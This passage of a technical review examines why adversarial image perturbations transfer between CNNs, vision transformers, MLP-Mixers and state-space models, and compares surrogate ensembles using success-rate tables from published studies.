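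*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* tests the claim about regions. It locates them with Grad-CAM, which weights each grid of outputs from one of a network's late layers by how strongly it raises the score of the correct label, then adds up the grids. Large values mark the "attention area", a term that also applies to CNNs and does not refer to self-attention. The paper covers ResNet-18's attention area with random noise in 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measures how accurately other models classify them. As the covered area grew, the accuracy of CNNs fell by up to 30%, while that of ViTs fell by less than 10%.

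Part of that difference may come from ViTs coping better with missing pieces anywhere in an image, not only in a CNN's attention area. Paul and Chen masked random squares and compared a large BiT with ViT-L/16. With 10% of the image masked, the BiT lost 4 points of accuracy and the ViT lost 1.6. With half of it masked, they lost 27 and 22.6 points. The gap in the ResNet-18 test is wider than the gap for large random masks, which suggests that the location of the mask matters too, but the comparison is rough because the models differ.

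The bigger problem is that the explanation is symmetric. If CNNs and ViTs rely on different regions, attacks should transfer poorly in both directions. To explain the asymmetry, ViTs would have to rely on most of the regions that CNNs use, but not the other way round. This is plausible, since self-attention can draw on the whole image from the first layer. Testing it would mean masking the regions a ViT attends to and measuring the accuracy of CNNs, but the experiment took its masks only from ResNet-18.

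It is also unclear how closely a perturbation follows the attention area. An attack that caps the change to each pixel and uses the sign function changes nearly every pixel, including those that hardly matter to the surrogate. Aldahdooh and colleagues looked at attacks that can concentrate their changes. In their sample pictures of a goose and a dog, the perturbations for CNNs and for plain ViTs both fell mostly on the animal. Two pictures are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that attacks on the two families change different parts of an image.

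### Attacks that make poor use of ViTs

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, asked why attacks built on ViTs transferred only moderately well to other models, and why larger ViTs were no better as surrogates than small ones, although they are more accurate and learn richer features. They argue that those features could help an attacker, but the usual attacks fail to use them.

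A ViT is a stack of blocks, each made up of a self-attention layer and a small feed-forward network. Along with the patch tokens, it has a class token that gathers information from the patches as it passes through the blocks. The classifier at the end uses only the final class token. An ordinary attack raises only the loss on this classifier's output, so it affects the features in earlier blocks only indirectly. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, momentum attacks that fooled the last block of a DeiT often failed to fool the early ones.

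Naseer and colleagues' first remedy, which they call a self-ensemble, needs no training. The class token has the same length after every block, so the final classifier accepts the token from any block. A DeiT with 12 blocks becomes 12 classifiers that share most of their weights, and the attack raises the loss of all of them together. However, training had fitted the classifier only to the last class token, and the tokens from the first six blocks gave almost zero accuracy.

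The second remedy, token refinement, adds a small trained module after each transformer block. The module arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14×14 grid, runs a convolutional block over the grid and averages the result into a single vector. It also passes the class token through a linear layer, adds the output to that vector and sends the sum to the classifier. Training updates only these modules and takes one pass through the ImageNet training set.

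The table shows how often momentum attacks from three sizes of DeiT fooled ResNet-152, in percent, at a budget of 16/255.

| Surrogate | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary attack | Every block | Every block, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 5 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 54.0 |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 45.1 | 49.5 | 61.7 |
| DeiT-B | 86 | 44.7 | 54.3 | 70.2 |

With the ordinary attack, the largest surrogate was no better than the smallest, which has a seventeenth of the parameters, but with both remedies, success rates rose steadily with size. This is good evidence that the ordinary attack failed to use most of what the larger ViTs had learned.

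However, a ViT's own features may not account for the whole gain. For DeiT-B, attacking every block added 10 points and refinement added another 16. Refinement adds a convolutional block trained on ImageNet, so the surrogate is no longer a pure ViT, and some of the improvement on CNN targets may come from that block. It can't all come from the block, because DeiT-B's success rate on ViT-L, another transformer, rose almost as much, from 57.5% to 81.3%.

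If this argument is right, ordinary attacks understate how good ViTs are as surrogates, but it doesn't explain why ViTs are hard targets. Even with the ordinary attack, DeiT-B fooled ResNet-152 about as often as VGG-19, a CNN, did (44.7% against 47.0%), and it fooled ViT-L more than four times as often (57.5% against 12.8%). The momentum figures are safer to compare because, for some of the other attacks, the success rates printed for VGG-19 are identical to those in a neighbouring row or for a different attack, which is probably a copying error.

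In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that transfer improved when they switched off a few randomly chosen attention blocks during the attack, but got worse when they switched off too many. They took this as a sign that some attention maps (the weights that decide how much each token draws on every other) cause the perturbation to overfit.

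Their attack keeps these maps but randomizes some of them. In a ViT-B, it multiplies every weight in five of the blocks by a random number between −24 and 26, then rescales each row to sum to 1. Ren and colleagues show that large random factors push the weights towards 0 or 1, where the gradient through the rescaling is close to zero. The slope of the rescaling is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at a weight of 0.5, but only about 0.01 at a weight of 0.99. The attack therefore depends less on this one network's exact attention pattern.

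The method also averages tokens across steps, adding 0.3 times the running total from previous steps to 0.8 times the current tokens. Across 13 targets (seven ViTs and six CNNs), its average success rate was up to 7 points higher than that of the best earlier method, which changed only the gradients.

Guesmi and Shafique scale each token's gradient by the token's importance, aiming to keep the gradients of important tokens and shrink the rest. They measure importance by the length of the token's vector, on the view that long vectors mark meaningful parts of the image. Their printed formula multiplies each token's gradient by γ + λ(1 − α), where α is the token's importance from 0 to 1. With a positive λ, this gives the largest factor to the least important tokens, the reverse of what they describe. The improvement over ATT may still be real, but their explanation for it is hard to accept until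 someone resolves this mismatch.

All these attacks follow gradients, so the asymmetry could still come from differences between the two families' gradients. For example, a CNN's gradients might tailor the perturbation more closely to that network. Aldahdooh and colleagues provide a check, because they also built adversarial images without gradients. Square Attack changes random square areas of the picture and keeps the changes that move the model's scores toward a misclassification. RayS uses only the model's final label and searches for the direction in which the smallest change to the picture alters that label. They ran both attacks on ViTs, ViTs with added local processing, and three CNNs, using 1,000 pictures that every model had labelled correctly, and then tried each adversarial image on the other models.

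Images built on the ViTs fooled CNNs much more often than images built on CNNs fooled the ViTs. So gradients can't be the whole cause of the asymmetry, no matter how much gradient attacks on ViTs improve.

Perturbation size may partly explain the RayS results. RayS searches for the smallest change that works, and Aldahdooh and colleagues note that it needed larger, visible changes against the ViTs with local processing. Larger changes are likely to transfer better whatever the architecture. But Shao and colleagues found that transfer was easier in the same direction with a one-step gradient attack, which changes nearly every pixel by the full budget whichever model it starts from, so perturbation size is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

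### Short reach

The last explanation is that a CNN surrogate has small receptive fields in its early layers, so a perturbation built on it should disturb local patterns but have little effect on the long-range relations that a ViT uses. *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (Wu and Luo, 2025) therefore predicts that adversarial images should transfer better to ViTs if the CNN surrogate behaves less locally during the attack.

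An extra step added to a ResNet-50 swaps values between positions in some of its feature maps (the grids of outputs that its filters produce). One version randomly shuffles the values across a whole map, and the other swaps each value with one of its four neighbours. The step has no weights and needs no arithmetic, and attacking 5,000 pictures took 4.3 minutes with it and 4.2 without.

Both versions improved transfer. With I-FGSM, 50 steps and a budget of 8/255, attacks made on the plain ResNet-50 fooled four ViTs (ViT-B, DeiT-B, Swin-B and BEiT-B) 4.3% of the time on average. Random shuffling raised this to 16.1% and neighbour swaps to 25.5%. The best earlier attack in the comparison stayed below 13% on all four. Adding momentum and random resizing to neighbour swaps raised the rate on ViT-B from 25.4% to only 29.7%.

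The prediction was correct, but that doesn't show that long reach was the cause. If it were, random shuffling should have worked best, since it can move a value from one corner of the feature map to the other. Neighbour swaps move a value by only one position, equivalent to a few pixels in the image, yet they worked better on every target. However, the two versions also differed in other ways. Wu and Luo applied them at different depths, and shuffled an average of 6% of the channels, compared with 30% for the swaps. When they varied these settings, shuffling worked well only in small amounts, and they think that more of it destroys the structure of the features.

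Neighbour swaps also made CNN targets much easier to fool, raising the average success rate on seven of them from 34.3% to 60.4%. This gain is larger than the one on the ViTs in percentage points but smaller in odds, which rose about threefold on the CNNs and nearly eightfold on the ViTs. Gains on both families would be expected if the swaps mainly stop the perturbation from depending on exact positions, as random resizing does. Wu and Luo suggest a similar effect, in which the surrogate becomes a slightly different network at every step, so that attacking it resembles attacking an ensemble.

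MLP-Mixer is better for separating the effects of reach and frequency because it has the long reach of a ViT but the frequency profile of a CNN. In Shao and colleagues' filtering test, it was about as sensitive to high frequencies as ConvNeXt. If that sensitivity made models easy to fool from a CNN, attacks built on ResNet-50 should fool Mixer about as often as they fool CNNs. But in Wu and Luo's tests, the plain ResNet-50 attack fooled Mixer-B 8.8% of the time, compared with 4.4% for ViT-B and 18.9% for the hardest to fool of the seven CNNs. It fooled two other networks built from fully connected layers 7.9% and 7.1% of the time.

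Reach therefore seems to explain better than frequency why attacks built on CNNs fail on ViTs, although Mixer also splits images into patches as ViTs do and may share other relevant properties with them. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports that attacks built on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T fooled Mixer and a similar network, ResMLP, clearly more often than attacks built on CNNs did. Swin-T fits the reach explanation less well than ViT-B/16 because its attention works only within small windows.

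## Which architectural differences separate models

Whether a network uses attention doesn't by itself determine how easily attacks transfer to or from it. MLP-Mixer has no attention, yet attacks made on a CNN fool it less easily than they fool other CNNs. Swin is a weaker surrogate than ViT-B/16, though both use attention. To find which design features affect transfer, Hwang and colleagues measured it between every pair of their 69 ImageNet classifiers and compared the designs of the pairs.

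### A similarity score built from transfer rates

Their score, Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), treats two models as similar if attacks pass easily between them:

SAT(A, B) = ln( max{ εₛ, 100 × [ wrong(A, B) + wrong(B, A) ] / 2n } )

Here n is the number of images that both models label correctly before any attack, and wrong(A, B) is how many of them A mislabels after an attack built on B. The small constant εₛ keeps the logarithm defined when no attack transfers, and is unrelated to the perturbation budget. The rest of the expression inside the logarithm is the average of the two transfer rates in percent. The maximum score is ln 100, or about 4.6, and a score one point higher means an average rate 2.7 times as high.

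Averaging the two directions hides any asymmetry. Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer rates of 44.0% and 23.8% between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, which average 33.9% and give a SAT of 3.52. A pair of models with a 33.9% transfer rate in both directions would get the same score.

Hwang and colleagues also tried a version of the score that uses only one direction and takes less compute. Its correlation with the full score was 0.82, but some correlation is expected because the full score is an average that includes that direction. If the two directions varied equally and independently, the correlation would still be about 0.71. With equal variance, 0.82 implies a correlation of only about 0.35 between the directions, ignoring the effect of the logarithm.

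The 69 models all have ImageNet accuracies between 79% and 83%, so differences in accuracy can't explain much of the result. The original ResNet-50 is less accurate than that, so the one in this set must have been trained with a newer recipe. The attack ran for 50 steps with ε = 8/255 on 5,000 images. Eight of the models were also tested with AutoAttack, a much stronger set of attacks, and their scores were nearly the same as under the 50-step attack (correlation 0.98). Their scores were also similar when the attack could use only low frequencies.

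The average SAT over all pairs was 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%. Because SAT is logarithmic, this rate is a geometric mean, and the ordinary mean must be higher. For example, rates of 5% and 45% have a geometric mean of 15% but an ordinary mean of 25%. Pairs of models with the same architecture have an SAT well above 2.73, even when their training differs.

### Which design components matter

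Hwang and colleagues described each model by 13 design components, including its base architecture, input layer, normalization and activation function. They trained a regression model to predict a pair's SAT from the components in which the two models differ. To rank the components, they shuffled each one's values and measured how much worse the predictions became.

Base architecture separated models the most. Its categories include CNNs, ViTs, MLP-Mixers, CNN-transformer hybrids and networks found by automated search. The input layer, which turns pixels into the first set of features, mattered about as much as normalization, the activation function or the presence of attention layers. Depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately to save computation, hardly mattered.

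The low rank of attention doesn't show that attention is a minor difference between models. In the published coding, "2D self-attention" refers to CNNs with added attention layers, and ViT, DeiT and Swin are all marked "no". Whether a network uses attention throughout is instead part of its base architecture.

Some design choices also tend to occur together. All 11 transformers use layer normalization and GeLU, while most of the ResNets and their relatives use batch normalization and ReLU. When two components usually vary together, the regression may attribute their effect to either one, so the exact order is less reliable than the finding that both the base architecture and the input layer matter.

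### Ten groups of models

Hwang and colleagues also grouped the models using only the SAT scores. They set the number of groups at ten in advance, so that number is not a finding. The table lists some members of each group.

| Group | Examples | What most members share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ViT-S/16, DeiT-S, DeiT-B, ResMLP-S24 | 16×16 patches and a grid that never shrinks |
| 2 | Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T, ResMLP-B24 | 4×4 patches, layer normalization |
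| 3 | PiT-S, Visformer-S, XCiT-T12 | Transformers, many with features borrowed from CNNs |
| 4 | BoTNet-26, HaloNet-50 | CNNs with added attention layers, 256-pixel images |
| 5 | SE-BoTNet-33, GC-ResNet-50 | CNNs that also reweight their channels, 256-pixel images |
| 6 | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Xception-65 | ResNets and close relatives |
| 7 | EfficientNet-B2, MixNet-XL | CNNs found by automated search |
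| 8 | NFNet-L0, ResNeSt-50 | CNNs that start with a stack of 3×3 filters |
| 9 | ViT-B/32, RegNetX-320, HRNet-W32 | Little in common |
| 10 | CSPResNet-50, CSPDarkNet-53 | CNNs, mostly with "leaky" ReLU activations |

The groups still partly separate CNNs from ViTs. Six of the ten groups contain only CNNs, and a plain ViT never shares a group with a plain ResNet. CNNs fill more groups partly because they make up 47 of the 69 models. But the split within the CNNs is as clear as the one between CNNs and ViTs, and several models are grouped with the other type.

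ConvNeXt-T is the best example of a CNN grouped with transformers, including Swin-T. In the coding, it differs from Swin-T in 2 of the 13 components (base architecture and depthwise convolution) and from ResNet-50 in 5. Swin-T differs from ViT-S/16 in 3, so by this count it is closer to a CNN than to the original transformer design.

The two ViTs are in different groups. ViT-S/16 is with the DeiTs, while ViT-B/32, which uses 32×32 patches, is in group 9 with several CNNs. Their coding differs only in the input layer. They also differ in size, which is not one of the 13 components. But DeiT-S and DeiT-B differ in size too and share a group, so patch size is the more likely reason for the split. ResMLP, a network with no attention, is also split between groups. The version with 16×16 patches is in the ViT group, and the one with 8×8 patches is with Swin.

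The input layer's strong influence makes sense, because every gradient that reaches the pixels passes back through it. Still, ViT-B/32 may not resemble its neighbours much, since the method has to place every model somewhere and can put models together that are not close to any others.

### State-space models and other newer designs

Since then, researchers have tested a design that is neither a CNN nor a ViT. A state-space model reads the patches one after another and keeps a running summary, its hidden state, which it updates at each patch:

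hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ,  yₜ = C·hₜ

Here xₜ is the current patch, hₜ the hidden state and yₜ the output. Information can travel across the whole image, as in a ViT, but computation grows only linearly with the number of patches. Mamba computes B and C from the input instead of keeping them fixed. VMamba, a version of Mamba for images, scans the patches in four directions and shrinks its grid from stage to stage, as Swin does.

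In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, Du, Li and Xu (2024) attacked VMamba from several transformers with a very small budget of 1/255. Attacks from Swin-S lowered the accuracy of VMamba-S from 83.5% to 76.1%, while attacks from DeiT-S and ViT-S lowered it to 79.6% and 80.8%. They attribute the stronger transfer from Swin-S to the shrinking grid that Swin and VMamba share.

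Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) tested more pairs in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, using a momentum attack with a budget of 8/255. The table converts the target accuracies they reported to error rates in percent, for every pairing of five models. Probably only a few of the errors would have happened without an attack, since the images seem to be easy. ViT-B kept 93% accuracy under the weakest attack, above its normal ImageNet accuracy of 84.4%.

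| Model A | Model B | A to B | B to A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | VMamba-T | 53.0 | 49.2 | 51.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | 55.8 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| Swin-T | VMamba-T | 30.3 | 46.2 | 38.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | ResNet-50 | 30.5 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| ResNet-50 | VMamba-T | 27.0 | 28.5 | 27.7 |
| Swin-T | ViT-S | 17.5 | 29.1 | 23.3 |
| Swin-T | ResNet-50 | 16.1 | 24.7 | 20.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | 20.8 | 17.8 | 19.3 |
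| ResNet-50 | ViT-S | 17.4 | 20.1 | 18.8 |
| ViT-S | VMamba-T | 16.8 | 18.4 | 17.6 |

The top three pairs are drawn from a convolutional network, a transformer and a state-space model. Attacks transfer more often between ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T than between the two CNNs, ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50, or the two transformers, Swin-T and ViT-S. This agrees with the groups Hwang and colleagues found using different images and a different attack.

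A shrinking grid can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 also has one but is much further from VMamba-T than ConvNeXt-T is. The three models at the top are all recent, and ConvNeXt's designers copied Swin, so similar training recipes may also contribute.

Attacks do not always transfer easily between models that share the state-space layer. Malik and colleagues also tested an earlier version of VMamba-T, and attacks between the two versions succeeded 44% of the time on average, less often than attacks between the newer version and ConvNeXt-T. They included MambaVision, which combines state-space layers with attention, only in their single-step tests. In those tests, attacks succeeded on average 24% of the time between MambaVision-T and VMamba-T and 29% of the time between ConvNeXt-T and VMamba-T.

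The table also shows differences that are lost in the averages. Swin-T does worse as the surrogate than as the target in all four of its pairs, by over 20 points with ConvNeXt-T.

With CNN surrogates, hybrid targets tend to be harder to fool than CNNs and easier to fool than transformers. With ten tries per picture, the generator in *NAT* fooled CNNs 93.9% of the time, hybrids 74.1% and transformers 44.9%. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the plain average over four CNNs fooled PiT 52.6% of the time and Visformer 67.5%, compared with 32.2% for the ViT. Visformer was also slightly easier to fool than Swin. Success rates on models described as transformers can therefore differ by a factor of two.

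### Whether similar features predict transfer

SAT measures similarity by transfer, so it can't show whether attacks transfer well between networks that are similar by an independent measure. Klause and Bunzel (2025) looked for such a link in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, using 20 CNNs and no ViTs. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares which images two layers represent as alike and ranges from 0 to 1.

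The networks' scores were close together, from 0.32 for VGG-11 and DenseNet-201 to 0.57 for SqueezeNet and MNASNet, two small networks designed for phones. Klause and Bunzel also tried a version that compares only layers at similar depths, which spread the scores more widely. Neither version's scores correlated consistently with the success of transferred attacks on any of four correlation measures.

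A decision tree seemed to do better on targeted black-box attacks, predicting their success rates to within one point 96% of the time. For untargeted white-box attacks, however, its squared error was 34% higher than that of always guessing the average. Its inputs also included the number of layers in each network, which largely identifies a network in a set of 20, and the same networks appeared in its training and test pairs. The tree may therefore have learned which networks are easy targets rather than anything about similarity.

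Klause and Bunzel's success rates are also odd. Targeted attacks transferred better than untargeted ones, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change to an image transferred more than 90% of the time, although such attacks usually transfer poorly. These figures would make more sense as the share of images that the target still labelled correctly. If so, the conclusion that large, complex networks are the easiest targets should be reversed, which would fit the tests by Awad and colleagues. The lack of a consistent correlation would still hold, because Klause and Bunzel ignored the sign of the correlations.

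The study tested only CNNs, so CKA might still separate CNNs from ViTs. Its results suggest that within one family, comparing networks' internal features is a poor substitute for running the attack.

### Different is not the same as useful

An additional surrogate is useful if it helps fool targets that the existing ones miss, which depends on the targets. Low transfer between two surrogates shows only that attacks made on either one often fail against the other, so choosing surrogates with the lowest mutual transfer will not necessarily produce the best set.

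An attacker who already has ViT-S might consider adding ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt-T. In the figures from Malik and colleagues, the two differ from ViT-S by almost the same amount, with average error rates of 18.8% and 19.3%. Against Swin-T, however, attacks built on ConvNeXt-T succeeded 55.8% of the time, compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50. Against DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 did better, at 61.2% compared with 38.8% for ConvNeXt-T. A score that compares only the surrogates could not have shown that the better choice depends on the target.

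A model can also be different from others because attacks built on it transfer poorly to nearly all of them. Attacks built on VGG-16 fooled Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T and VMamba-T between 19% and 21% of the time. Attacks built on ConvNeXt-T fooled VGG-16 54.8% of the time, so the average for that pair is 38%. A symmetric score, which averages both directions, would therefore rate VGG-16 as more similar to ConvNeXt-T than ResNet-50 is, mostly because VGG-16 is easy to fool.

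Two surrogates' success rates on the intended target do not determine how much an attacker gains by using both, because their attacks may fool the target on the same images. If attacks from each succeed on 50 of 100 images, an attacker who tries both could fool the target on anywhere from 50 to 100 of them.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a more formal account of the problem in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They imagine a population of models from which both the surrogates and the target come. The best possible adversarial image x* is the one with the highest average loss over that population, and the transferability error of any other image x is how far it falls short. With a squared loss, this error splits into three parts:

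error(x) = L(x*) − [ f̄(x) − y ]² − Var f(x)

Here L(x*) is the average loss of the best image, f̄(x) is the models' average output on x, y is the correct label and Var f(x) is the variance of the outputs. Yao and colleagues call the second term vulnerability and the third diversity. Both terms reduce the error, so Yao and colleagues advise choosing surrogates that are strong and diverse, but they note that the two terms trade off against each other.

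For example, let the correct label be +1 and the population consist of two models. If an image makes both models output −1, the average output is −1, so vulnerability is (−1 − 1)² = 4, diversity is 0, and the total is 4. If an image fools only one model, the outputs are −1 and +1, so vulnerability falls to 1, diversity rises to 1, and the total is 2. The second image produces more diversity but is the worse attack, and it is the typical result of attacking one of two dissimilar models.

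The formula also assumes that the surrogates come from the same population as the target. If an attacker samples only ResNets, none of the surrogates will represent a ViT, however diverse they are.

The benefit Hwang and colleagues found from combining models with low SAT was in classification accuracy. Averaging the outputs of five models cut the error, relative to the models' own average, by 12.6% when all five came from one group, 14.1% when each came from a different group, and 14.0% when the five were picked at random. Averaging helps because dissimilar classifiers make different mistakes, so the correct outputs can outweigh the wrong ones. An attacker has a harder task, because one small perturbation must work on all of the surrogates at once, and the more they differ, the more likely they are to require opposite changes to the same pixel.

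## What a mixed ensemble gains over an ensemble of one family

Adding a ViT to a set of CNNs makes the attack harder to optimize but more likely to succeed against a second model family. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the attacker scores the result, and the obvious metrics lead to different conclusions.

The plain mean averages an attack's success rates on CNN and ViT targets, and it suits an attacker who thinks the two families are equally likely. The lower family average is the smaller of the two rates, and it suits an attacker who knows nothing about the target and wants a floor on the success rate. Suppose one set of surrogates fools CNNs 90% of the time and ViTs 50% of the time, while another manages 68% and 66%. The first set scores higher on the plain mean (70% against 67%), and the second scores higher on the lower family average (66% against 50%). A set that beats another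 on both families scores higher on both measures.

### Sets of equal size on ImageNet

The most direct comparison comes from Tang, Wang and colleagues, in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024). They built seven sets of three or four surrogates, ran a ten-step momentum attack on each set with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested the resulting images on three CNNs (ResNet-50, BiT-101 and WRN50-2, a ResNet with wider layers) and three ViTs (ViT-B, DeiT-B and Swin-B). Their attack, SMER, uses the surrogates one at a time instead of averaging them. The table gives SMER's success rates in percent, and the two scores are calculated from the family averages. In the surrogates' names, T and S stand for "tiny" and "small".

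| Surrogates | CNN targets | ViT targets | Plain mean | Lower family average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-50 | 87.5 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T | 81.9 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 69.1 |
| Inception-v3, ViT-T, Swin-T | 71.3 | 85.7 | 78.5 | 71.3 |
| ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T | 70.9 | 93.6 | 82.3 | 70.9 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-50, Inception-v4 | 91.4 | 51.6 | 71.5 | 51.6 |
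| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T, DeiT-T | 85.8 | 83.4 | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T, ViT-S | 80.0 | 98.3 | 89.2 | 80.0 |

Among the sets of four, the all-ViT set has the highest plain mean (89.2, against 84.6 for the mixed set). The mixed set is not the best against either family, but it has the highest average against the family it fools less often (83.4, against 80.0 for the all-ViT set). The all-CNN set is the best against CNNs but comes last on both scores, because it fools ViTs only about half the time.

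An attacker with some idea of the target can do better than relying on either score. If the target is a CNN with probability p, the expected success rate is p times the CNN rate plus (1 − p) times the ViT rate. With these figures, the all-ViT set is best when p is below about 72%, the all-CNN set when p is above about 85%, and the mixed set only in between. The plain mean corresponds to p = 50%, where the all-ViT set is best.

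Tang and colleagues also ran the same sets with AdaEA, the adaptive weighting from Chen and colleagues, and found the same pattern with different margins. The mixed set led by almost ten points on the lower family average (71.6 against 61.9), while the all-ViT set led by two on the plain mean. The range of p in which the mixed set is best widens to about 57% to 86%. The case for mixing therefore depends partly on the attack, and in this comparison it was weaker under the stronger attack.

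With three surrogates, mixing gained almost nothing under SMER. The lower of the two family averages was 71.3 for the better of the two mixed sets and 70.9 for three ViTs, and the mixed set did eight points worse against ViTs.

### Surrogates that are related to the targets

These averages also depend on which targets resemble which surrogates. Every ViT target in that comparison has a smaller version in the all-ViT set: ViT-T and ViT-S for ViT-B, DeiT-T for DeiT-B, and Swin-T for Swin-B. The mixed set of four has smaller versions of ViT-B and DeiT-B but no Swin model, and it fooled Swin-B only 66.7% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the all-ViT set.

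Without Swin-B as a target, the mixed set's average on the remaining ViTs rises to 91.8, and the all-ViT set's to 99.0. The all-ViT set's lead on the plain mean shrinks from 4.6 points to less than one. The mixed set's lead on the lower of the two family averages grows from 3.4 points to 5.8, because its weaker family is now the CNNs. Much of the apparent advantage of using only ViTs therefore came from having a Swin surrogate when one of the three ViT targets was also a Swin.

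The mixed set of four also benefits from containing ResNet-18, because all three CNN targets are ResNets or derived from them. Two swaps among the sets of three suggest how much this matters. In the set of three ViTs, replacing DeiT-T with Inception-v3, which is not a ResNet, raised the average on CNN targets by only 0.4 points and lowered the average on ViTs by 7.9. Then replacing Swin-T with ResNet-18 raised the CNN average by 10.6 points and lowered the ViT average by 16.6. The gain on CNNs may thus come from including a ResNet rather than from including a CNN, and separating the two effects would require CNN targets that are not ResNet-like.

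The choice of targets alone can change the averages by more than the differences between ensembles. In another test, Tang and colleagues used the same attack and the same four mixed surrogates against five CNNs and six ViTs. The averages were 90.8 on the CNNs and 88.4 on the ViTs, each five points higher than in the composition table.

### A test on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found a case where mixing did harm. They used I-FGSM with a budget of 8/255 and compared plain averaging with AdaEA, which gives more weight to surrogates whose perturbations also work on the others and drops the parts of the image where the gradients disagree. Their targets were the CNNs ResNet-50, WRN101-2 (another wide ResNet) and BiT-101, and the ViTs ViT-B, DeiT-B and Swin-S.

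| Surrogates | Plain average, CNN targets | Plain average, ViT targets | AdaEA, CNN targets | AdaEA, ViT targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-50 | 50.9 | 10.7 | 56.8 | 13.6 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T | 26.5 | 12.5 | 30.9 | 18.6 |
| Inception-v3, ViT-T, Swin-T | 15.4 | 30.2 | 25.6 | 48.0 |
| ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T | 36.7 | 69.8 | 36.5 | 72.7 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T, DeiT-T | 31.6 | 24.4 | 42.9 | 51.0 |
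| ResNet-18, ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T | 43.8 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-50, ViT-T | 57.3 | 22.5 | 63.8 | 30.6 |

With plain averaging, an ensemble of three ViTs beat one of two CNNs and two ViTs on both target families, by 36.7 to 31.6 on CNNs and 69.8 to 24.4 on ViTs. The mixed ensemble did worse despite having an extra surrogate and including a ResNet, which should have helped against the CNN targets. The three ViTs also beat both mixed ensembles of three models on both target families, with both methods of combining surrogates.

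With AdaEA, the two-plus-two mixed set took the lead on CNNs (42.9 against 36.5) but still trailed on ViTs (51.0 against 72.7). It was ahead by the lower family average and behind by the plain mean, as in the ImageNet comparison by Tang and colleagues. However, the two sets differ in size, and Chen and colleagues did not test four ViTs. On ImageNet, adding ViT-S as a fourth ViT raised the average on CNN targets by nine points, so a fourth ViT might have erased the mixed set's six-point lead on CNNs.

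Adding a CNN to a fixed set of surrogates is a cleaner test. With plain averaging, adding ResNet-18 to the three ViTs raised the average on CNNs by 7 points but lowered the average on ViTs by 15. With AdaEA, it raised the average on CNNs by 13 points and left the average on ViTs unchanged. In this experiment, the better combination method avoided the loss on ViTs, so the main drawback of the extra CNN was the added computation.

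Swin-T again has a larger version, Swin-S, among the targets, but this time the overlap doesn't explain the result. Under plain averaging, examples made with the three ViTs fooled Swin-S 99.0% of the time. Excluding Swin-S lowers their average on ViT targets from 69.8% to 55.2%, still far above the 18.9% of the two-plus-two set. The overlap matters more for the set of Inception-v3, ViT-T and Swin-T, whose 30.2% average on ViTs combines 71.4% on Swin-S, 13.1% on DeiT-B and 6.2% on ViT-B.

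The all-CNN set also benefited from having a surrogate closely related to one of its targets. BiT-50 was a surrogate and BiT-101 a target, and the set fooled BiT-101 68.2% of the time. On the other two CNN targets, both ordinary ResNets, its plain average was 42.3%, against 41.1% for the three tiny ViTs, even though the CNN set included a ResNet.

It is unclear whether plain averaging hurts a mixed ensemble as much on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues ran the two-plus-two set on ImageNet with the same budget and number of steps. Plain averaging succeeded 54.0% of the time on CNNs and 38.7% on ViTs, compared with 29.2% and 23.9% on CIFAR-10, and AdaEA improved the overall average by only 3 points, compared with 18.5 on CIFAR-10. These results suggest that the penalty for plain averaging is mostly a CIFAR-10 problem. But *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*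 repeated the ImageNet comparison with the same four surrogates and budget, and there AdaEA gained 14 points on CNNs and 10.5 on ViTs. The two papers' ImageNet results are hard to compare because they used different step sizes and numbers of steps, and probably different images.

### Changing the ratio

*Ensemble Non-Attention* also includes the widest test of the proportion of CNNs to ViTs among the surrogates. Its attack, NAMEA, combines gradients from the image regions the surrogates rely on with gradients from the rest of the image. The test used ImageNet, I-FGSM with a budget of 8/255, eight CNN targets and nine ViT targets. Several of the ViTs, including PiT, Visformer, LeViT and ConViT, use design ideas from CNNs. The table gives NAMEA's average success rates in percent.

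| Surrogates | CNN targets | ViT targets | Lower family average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-101 | 41.8 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, DeiT-T | 43.3 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| ResNet-18, ViT-T, DeiT-T | 41.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T | 26.6 | 41.1 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-101, DeiT-T | 54.1 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T, DeiT-T | 51.0 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
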